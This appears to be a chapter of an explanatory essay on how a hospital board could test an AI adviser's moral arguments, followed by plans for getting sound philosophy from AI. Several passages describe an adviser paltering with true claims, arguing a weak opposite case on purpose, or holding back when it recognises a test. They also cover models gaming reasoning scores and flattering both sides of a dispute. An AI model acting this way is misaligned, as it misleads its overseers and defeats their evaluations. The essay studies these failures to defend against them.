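Most moral arguments are made in ordinary language, and the hospital adviser's case for screening won't be formalised in Isabelle before the board meets. The board can still test the argument in other ways. None of these tests is sound in the way that multiplying factors is, because an arguer who knows about a test can usually get round it, though some tests are much harder to get round than others.

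### Checking the facts separately

The board can list every claim in the argument that could be tested by measurement, and give the list to people who haven't heard the conclusion to check. Some claims need to be split first. For example, "The drug only prolongs suffering" combines a claim about patients' pain, which the hospital can investigate, with a judgement that the extra weeks aren't worth having.

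Removing false claims can greatly weaken a misleading argument. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Clearly false claims when arguing for the theory | Belief after arguments for | Belief after arguments against |
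|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 23% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Persuade, using only accurate claims | 6% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model, told to make only accurate claims, ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. But belief in the theory still rose a little on average. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, it rose by about 5 points when the model was told to be accurate and by more than 10 when it wasn't. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression.

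The hospital's adviser could mislead without lying by saying that the drug adds three weeks on average but omitting that one patient in ten lives for another year. A fact-checker who checks each claim will approve them all. To find the omission, the checker has to ask what a fair account would have included, which takes knowledge of the subject.

### Changing details that shouldn't matter

If two moral cases are alike in every way that matters, the right verdict must be the same for both. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general method for testing AI models whose answers people can't grade. The tester asks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then looks for answers that break that relation. If the model's answers break it, at least one of them must be wrong, though the check doesn't show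 which.

Researchers tested Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any human, for consistency. Rotating or mirroring certain board positions, which makes no difference to the game, changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. At least one of the two decisions in each of those cases must be wrong, whatever the right bail policy is.

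Van Nuenen and Sachdeva later applied the method to moral verdicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They took 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and asked four language models who was at fault. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, about the same rate as when a model answers the same question twice. Retelling the dispute from another point of view flipped 24.3%. If the retelling kept everything that matters morally, each flipped pair contains at least one wrong verdict, so at least 12% of the verdicts in this comparison were wrong.

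Another version of the test swaps the parties. If a model tells each of two neighbours that they are right and the other is wrong, it has made a mistake, though the difference could be excused if the neighbours mentioned different facts. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by including both accounts in full in every prompt. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "me" and "them" change, so 60 disputes become 240 prompts.

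Failing such a test is much more informative than passing it. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas, rewarding arguments that the model itself judged to be better. Reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts on difficult dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when people on opposite sides of a conflict each told their story, the trained model still sided with both in 44% of cases, hardly fewer than before. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

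Fluri and colleagues had found a similar pattern in forecasting. They told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, so that the two probabilities would add up to 100%. Serious failures of that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious inconsistencies between reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. An arguer that has learned to pass the tests it expects may therefore be no more consistent on other tests.

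A moral verdict can also be too stable. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives the example of someone who always pays off debts before "buying things for themselves". When the researchers changed the ending to "buying food for their children", people's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. This suggests that tests of stability should include some changes that ought to alter the verdict.

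An adviser can pass honestly designed consistency tests by applying a bad principle uniformly. If it gives half weight to everyone over 70, it will reach the same verdict however the board words the case and whichever patient the board describes first. The board could reveal the rule by changing a patient's age, but would see it as a flaw only if it already believed that age shouldn't matter.

### Asking for the opposite case

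Suppose the board asks its adviser for the best possible case for keeping the drug, then shows that case and the case for screening to separate groups of people. The case for screening convinces 80% of its readers and the case for the drug convinces 75%. At most one of these conclusions is true, so the adviser has convinced many people of something false. The likelihood ratio for being convinced is 80/75 if the conclusion for screening is true, and 75/80 if the conclusion for the drug is true. Both ratios are so close to 1 that a reader's conviction is almost no evidence that a conclusion is true.

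AI models seem able to argue both sides of moral questions effectively. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. Each of 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one version, and they came to give more weight to the kind of reasoning that version used. The effects of the two versions were about equally large, and both were still present two weeks later. Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment had a similar result with a single piece of advice.

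In both experiments, each person heard only one side. The best evidence on hearing both sides comes from factual questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic was true. The share who answered correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AI models. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, that share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

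Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a smaller benefit. They told people that a model was usually but not always right, and had some of them read its arguments for both answers before questioning it. Reading both arguments didn't make people more accurate overall, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong, which is useful to a listener whose main fear is a persuasive mistake. These experiments don't show whether hearing both sides also improves moral judgement, because they depended on an answer key.

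A dishonest adviser can defeat the test by deliberately making a weak case for the side it opposes. So the board should get the opposite case from another model, or from a fresh copy that doesn't know which side the first one took, and reward it for convincing people. The board should also vary which side goes first, because judges in earlier debate experiments tended to favour whoever spoke second.

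A sufficiently skilled arguer could make a convincing case for both sides of every question, even when one side is plainly right. A board that rejected any conclusion whose opposite could be argued convincingly would then accept nothing. The test would protect the board from being misled, but it would also make the board reject correct conclusions.

### Measuring the listener

The board could also measure how easily it is fooled. An experimenter gives the adviser true and false claims to argue for, on subjects where the experimenter knows the answers and the board doesn't, and records how often the board is convinced. If the board is convinced of 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio of being convinced is 90/60, or 1.5. Suppose the board gave a conclusion a 30% chance before hearing the argument, which is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 7,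 or about 39%.

By the same figures, the board remains unconvinced by 10% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a ratio of 1 to 4. If an argument fails to convince it, the 30% belief should therefore fall to about 10%, a much larger change than a convincing argument would justify for this board.

A reliable estimate takes a fair number of questions. With 100 true claims and 100 false ones, a measured ratio of 1.5 has an error range of about 1.3 to 1.8. With ten of each, the range is about 0.9 to 2.6, so the board couldn't rule out that its conviction was worthless as evidence.

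Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, come close to running this test. Students answered 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. These are the results when it argued against the student's own answer:

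| Student's confidence beforehand | Convinced of true answers | Convinced of false answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (first conversation, two experiments) | 84% | 57% | 1.5 |
| Low (last conversation, first experiment) | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |

The second ratio is so close to 1 that the difference may be chance. Students could tell truth from falsehood to some extent on questions they felt sure about, but apparently not at all on the others. A ratio measured on easy questions may therefore not hold for hard ones. People mostly want moral advice when they are unsure, so the lower ratio seems safer to use.

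The experiments also show why the listener has to keep a written record. When students learned the right answer after every conversation, an adviser that had been right four times convinced 95% of them in the fifth, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so the adviser's earlier errors made almost no difference to how often students followed it.

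Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, suggest that a ratio measured on factual questions wouldn't hold for moral ones, at least when the listeners are language models. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving any reasons. On factual questions, the models were on average 1.58 times as likely to correct a wrong answer under this pressure as to abandon a right one. On moral questions, the figure was 1.04.

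The comparison is weaker than it looks because the "right" moral answers were labels from an existing test, and before any pressure the models agreed with those labels only 50% of the time, no better than chance. If the labels had little to do with how the models judged the cases, we would expect a ratio near 1. People hearing full arguments might also behave differently. But there is no evidence here that a listener's skill with facts carries over to ethics, and a cautious board would treat its measured ratio as an upper limit.

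Even that limit depends on the adviser's effort. An adviser that recognises the test can deliberately argue badly for false claims. If it convinces the board of 90% of true claims and only 10% of false ones, the ratio looks like 9, but the adviser can still argue at full skill when the board decides about the drug. To prevent this, the experimenter has to reward it for convincing the board of false claims too, and make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary use. The ratio may also go out of date. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that models became less persuasive to quiz-takers over repeated interactions, whereas human persuaders didn't.

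### Scoring the reasoning

People who disagree about a verdict can often agree that an argument for it is careless. *MoReBench* (2025) therefore scores the moral reasoning of AI models without deciding which conclusion is right. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with doctorates or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, 23,018 in all.

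A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a certain person's interests, or to explain why one duty outweighs another. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage the reasoning, to +3, for something essential. A language model then marks which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. On average, the 14 AI models in the study satisfied about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only about 48% of those on weighing considerations against one another.

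The researchers also tested the criteria. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion, and other experts did so for the opposite. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This shows that the criteria are fair to both sides, as the researchers intended. But it also means that a high score is no evidence for the conclusion, because equally good reasoning for the opposite would have scored about as high.

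The scores can still expose an argument that ignores an affected group or never explains its trade-offs. But an arguer that knows roughly what the markers want can mention every consideration and then weigh them however it likes. Length also helps. In three of the five model families, the smallest model scored highest, apparently because it wrote out more of its reasoning. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that a model trained on a score for argument quality used "because" less and "must" and "should" more, and that the reward was most strongly associated with this kind of commanding language.

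A second expert reviewed each set of criteria, and the research team reviewed the result. This should catch slips and personal quirks, but not a mistake that most moral philosophers share. One type of criterion penalises advice to do anything illegal. Helping someone escape from slavery was illegal in the United States in the 1850s, so an adviser who recommended it would have lost marks.

### Judging the premises first

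People look harder for faults in an argument's premises when they dislike its conclusion, and may not look at all when they like it. To avoid this, the board could rate each premise before it knows the conclusion. Its ratings would then limit how much it could consistently doubt a conclusion that follows from the premises.

The evidence for this procedure is indirect. Recchia and colleagues mention delaying an AI system's answer as a proposed remedy for confirmation bias, but they tested other remedies. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions given to language models, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, only about two-thirds of the verdicts stayed the same. So the order of judgement can matter a lot, at least for language models, but this result doesn't show which order is better.

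Hiding the conclusion also removes evidence, since an appalling conclusion, like the one about the surgeon, can be a good reason to doubt a premise. An arguer can exploit this by choosing premises that sound harmless until someone sees what they imply. It can also choose the order of presentation, which influenced even professional philosophers' acceptance of general principles in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment.

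The board can limit both problems by mixing the premises with unrelated statements, rating them, and rating them again after it has seen the conclusion. If the members' confidence that all years of life count equally falls from 90% to 50%, they have found the premise they need to discuss. The change in ratings can't show whether they have corrected a mistake or are making excuses.

### How far each test reaches

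The table sets the tests beside the parts of the hospital argument, except for its logic, which a program can check.

| Test | What it examines | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | Factual premises | True claims selected to mislead |
| Changing details | Whether the adviser applies its moral premises and weights uniformly | A bad principle applied to everyone |
| Opposite case | How far persuasion depends on the side the adviser takes | A deliberately weak opposite case |
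| Measuring the listener | How well the listener tells true claims from false ones | An adviser that holds back during the test |
| Scoring reasoning | Whether the argument covers the main considerations and explains its trade-offs | Careful reasoning towards a false conclusion |
| Premises first | Moral premises, one at a time | Premises with hidden implications |

These tests offer the least protection against errors in weighing considerations. Criteria can require the adviser to explain why the years gained by screening outweigh what the hospital owes its present patients, and a consistency test can check whether the adviser uses the same weights in the next case. The board still has to decide for itself whether those weights are right.

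## Can a way of reasoning be tested where its conclusions cannot?

The hospital board can't check whether its adviser has correctly weighed the years gained by screening against what the hospital owes its present patients. But it could test the adviser's way of reasoning on questions with known answers, such as which treatments later turned out to help. If that way of reasoning does well on those questions and also supports screening, this may be a reason to trust the conclusion.

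In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research group Forethought, the ethics blogger Matthew Adelstein (pen name Bentham's Bulldog) discusses several plans for getting philosophical answers from AI, including one of this kind. He accepts that philosophical answers are "generally unverifiable", but puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. This is a personal guess, and he doesn't say when it might happen.

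One reason for the optimism is that people already seem to know things that nobody can verify. For example, stars that have moved beyond the visible universe presumably still exist. Astronomers have tested physical laws on the stars they can see, and nothing in those laws implies that a star vanishes when it moves out of view. This shows that a method can work beyond the cases where people can test it. Ethics requires a much larger extrapolation, since no tested law covers what a hospital owes its patients.

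### Shulman's plan

Bentham's Bulldog credits what is arguably the most promising plan to Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI. It goes like this:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AI systems with different *epistemic constitutions*, which are sets of principles about how to reason. One might rely heavily on intuitions, while another prefers simple theories.
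2. They test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They pick the constitution that does best, or several that do well.
4. They ask the systems with those constitutions philosophical questions and trust the answers, perhaps after combining them.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says such a constitution could contain rules such as asking whether you would judge a case the same way if the political sides were swapped, or stating a hypothesis before looking at the data. He says that perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate. Some journals now accept studies based on their plans and promise to publish them whatever the results, and these studies replicate about as well as they should. So we can show that a rule of reasoning works without judging each conclusion separately.

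Shulman wants the set of rules to be small and simple, because a long enough list could just contain the answers its writers wanted. A small set also reduces the risk of choosing rules that scored well by luck. If 1,000 worthless sets of rules gave random answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, at least one would probably get 17 or more right.

Developers can avoid this by asking many more questions, but the tests most like philosophy are scarce. Shulman suggests giving an AI only what people knew in 1900 and seeing whether it could predict quantum mechanics. This is a good test of reasoning from little evidence, but history has few discoveries of that size, and they aren't independent. Training an AI on the right answers about quantum mechanics would also shift its answers about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

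Better reasoning could improve moral debate even if none of it transfers to purely moral questions. Shulman recalls people arguing that women shouldn't be allowed into a profession because women didn't want to enter it. If that had been true, the ban would have had no purpose. A reasoner can spot this mistake without special knowledge of ethics.

### How much should an intuition count?

The main objection, from Bentham's Bulldog, is that good reasoning in checkable fields may differ from good reasoning in uncheckable ones. Constitutions could differ, for instance, in the weight they give to intuitions about particular cases. Such intuitions are often poor in physics, where many people expect a heavy ball to fall much faster than a light one of the same size. A reasoner whose constitution favours simple theories over these intuitions would probably do well in the tests. In ethics, the same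 reasoner might adopt a simple theory on which the surgeon should kill one healthy patient for the organs, and dismiss people's horror as one more bad intuition.

A small model shows how much damage the wrong weight can do. Suppose a reasoner combines two estimates of the same quantity, one from intuition and one from theory. Neither is biased in either direction, and their errors are unrelated. If *I* is the typical error of intuition and *T* is the typical error of theory, the most accurate combination uses

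weight on intuition = *T*² / (*I*² + *T*²)

Here are the results for a checkable field where theory is better and for ethics on the assumption that intuition is better there:

| Field | *I* | *T* | Best weight on intuition | Typical error with that weight | Typical error with a weight of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable field | 2 | 1 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ethics | 1 | 2 | 80% | 0.9 | 1.6 |

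A reasoner that learned the 20% weight in the checkable field and used it in ethics would do worse than someone relying on intuition alone, whose typical error is 1. The formula holds in both fields, but the tests measure *I* and *T* only in the checkable one. A general principle, such as trusting the more reliable source more, can therefore transfer even when the numbers needed to apply it do not.

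Testing constitutions in many fields would only partly help. An experienced nurse's hunch that a patient is about to get worse may deserve a lot of weight, while a beginner's hunch about quantum particles may deserve almost none. Developers would still have to decide the philosophical question of which of these a moral intuition resembles.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan seems to get about as close to the right answers as anyone can. If AI systems that reason superbly about everything else can't do philosophy, it is hard to see how people could ever be sure of the answers. That may be right, but it is only a reason to prefer this plan to others and doesn't show that the plan's answers are likely to be true.

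Developers could probably improve the plan by adding moral questions whose answers nearly everyone is confident about. This would catch a constitution that permits killing the healthy patient. It wouldn't be an independent check, though, and it couldn't distinguish between two constitutions that both prohibit torturing people for fun but differ on the hospital's budget.

Another reply is that superintelligent systems may have better intuitions because they would lack common human biases. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example that people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it. Lacking such biases would help in many cases, but people sometimes disagree about whether an intuition is a bias at all. Someone who thinks that no number of cured headaches could outweigh a life may be failing to imagine large numbers, or may be right that small benefits don't add up in that way.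 An AI that handles large numbers perfectly would still need a view on whether small benefits add up that way.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests trusting answers that very different approaches agree on. Agreement between systems is weaker evidence if they all learned from the same human writing and passed the same tests, because they may share a mistake. Disagreement would be more informative. If systems with five different constitutions did equally well in every checkable field but gave incompatible answers about the hospital, at most one could be right, and developers would have learned that success in checkable fields doesn't settle moral questions.

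Good reasoning habits seem more likely to carry over to philosophy if it isn't very different from other subjects. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, much like mathematics or computer science. This view is some reason to expect them to carry over. But mathematicians can check proofs and computer scientists can run programs, and calling ethics a science doesn't provide a similar way to check its answers.

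### Reasoning as people would on reflection

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), instead aims for AI systems that can do *human-like philosophy*, the kind that people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity. AI systems will need this ability because they will have to extend human concepts, such as honesty, to situations that no person has faced.

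This requires an AI to be both able and disposed to reason this way. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the ability, since they will understand human philosophy better than people do. It is harder to make them reason this way instead of in some other way they find equally natural.

Carlsmith asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to this case, but people might still want an AI to extend them in a way they would recognise as their own. Teaching an AI to do that may be more like bringing it up in a particular culture than teaching it mathematics.

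An AI could match human reflection without finding the truth. If moral realism is true, an AI that reasoned just as people would on reflection could repeat their errors about pigs. Another AI might find the truth by reasoning that people would never accept. People may also disagree even after reflection, and Carlsmith leaves open whose reflection the AI should then follow.

Whether an AI's philosophy is human-like is easier to test, at least in part, than whether it is true. Researchers could ask an AI to predict what a group of people will think about experiments on pigs after a month of reading and discussion, then compare the prediction with the group's actual views. But a month is a poor substitute for full reflection, and the result may depend on how the researchers run the discussion. Carlsmith describes an AI that can predict that people will answer a question differently depending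 on how it explains the question. Asking them won't show which answer they would endorse on reflection.

Carlsmith agrees that ethics provides no empirical feedback, but thinks much of philosophy may be ordinary clear thinking plus habits that have worked in other fields, such as preferring simple theories. This view gives Shulman's plan some support.

The preference for simplicity may not carry over to moral questions, though. It works in physics because many different things obey a few simple laws. If human values are a product of evolution and history, as Carlsmith thinks plausible, we have little reason to expect them to be simple. A constitution that did best in tests because it preferred simple theories might then be bad at human-like philosophy.

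An AI doesn't have to match human reasoning exactly. Carlsmith points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster. The most dangerous mistakes are the ones nobody can correct later.

### Would people recognise good philosophy?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, is more pessimistic. Dai's main concern is *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how people should do it. Unless people understand what makes philosophical reasoning correct, they may be unable to tell a competent AI philosopher from one that is persuasive and wrong.

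In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai (2019) compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its answer. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct, but someone watching never knows whether the current answer is the last one. A proof can end a debate in mathematics, but in philosophy there may always be another counterargument.

If people can't explain how philosophy works, they might try to train an AI to imitate it. Wei Dai divides the process into three parts: philosophers propose new arguments, they evaluate arguments, and what they have already heard changes how they do both. An AI might learn from examples how to evaluate arguments. But there are few examples of truly new ideas, and nobody can observe the changes inside a philosopher's mind. The AI could therefore agree with people about every past debate and still reach a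 different conclusion from theirs in a future one.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, though they could never have written it. If this holds in general, philosophers could grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning until the systems surpassed them, and those systems could then grade the next generation. According to Forethought, Fin Moorhouse, who hosted a podcast interview about the essay, doubted that this repeated grading would work well enough.

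The doubt seems justified, because philosophers who reject Parfit's conclusions still admire his work. Recognising excellent philosophy is therefore not the same as recognising true conclusions, and each generation of AI systems might argue better than the last without getting any closer to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal follower of Kant may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian.

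A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed another test. Researchers would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, then compare them with one another and with human reasoning that the models hadn't seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, that would be a reason for confidence. Wei Dai replied that the models could all fail on a class of philosophical problems that nobody had discovered yet, so nobody would know to test them on it.

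The same limit applies to Shulman's plan and seems hard to avoid. But nobody has tested human philosophers on undiscovered problems either. The objection is therefore a better argument against basing irreversible decisions on any philosophical advice, human or AI, than for preferring human advice.

Wei Dai would like people to understand philosophy at least as well as they now understand mathematics and science. Logic is a precedent, because people had to judge a proof largely by whether it convinced them until someone wrote down the rules that a proof checker's kernel now applies. Nobody knows whether philosophy has rules of its own that people could discover.

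In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai says that people are bad at philosophy, overestimate their ability and fall for plausible-sounding philosophical arguments. Wei Dai therefore wants humanity to put off building superintelligent AI during a long effort to correct such flaws. Wei Dai hopes this could succeed because people seem to have made progress over a very long time, though nobody fully understands why.

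The philosopher Toby Ord, who has called for a "Long Reflection" before humanity makes irreversible choices, replied that he was very sympathetic but not fully convinced. He wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. The lasting disagreement among philosophers may support the claim, but it doesn't show what better reasoning would look like.

Ord is optimistic because of humanity's progress over the past three thousand years, and would ideally allow thousands more years for the reflection. Ord and Wei Dai both judge the human way of reasoning by its results, as Shulman would judge an AI's, but they can only assess those results by today's moral opinion.

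Another reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares moral intuitions about very unfamiliar situations to a trend line extended far beyond the data. The reader suggests moving in small steps and deliberating after each one, beginning with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. A hospital board could similarly pay for screening for a year and then reconsider, although that would be too late for patients who needed the drug in the meantime.
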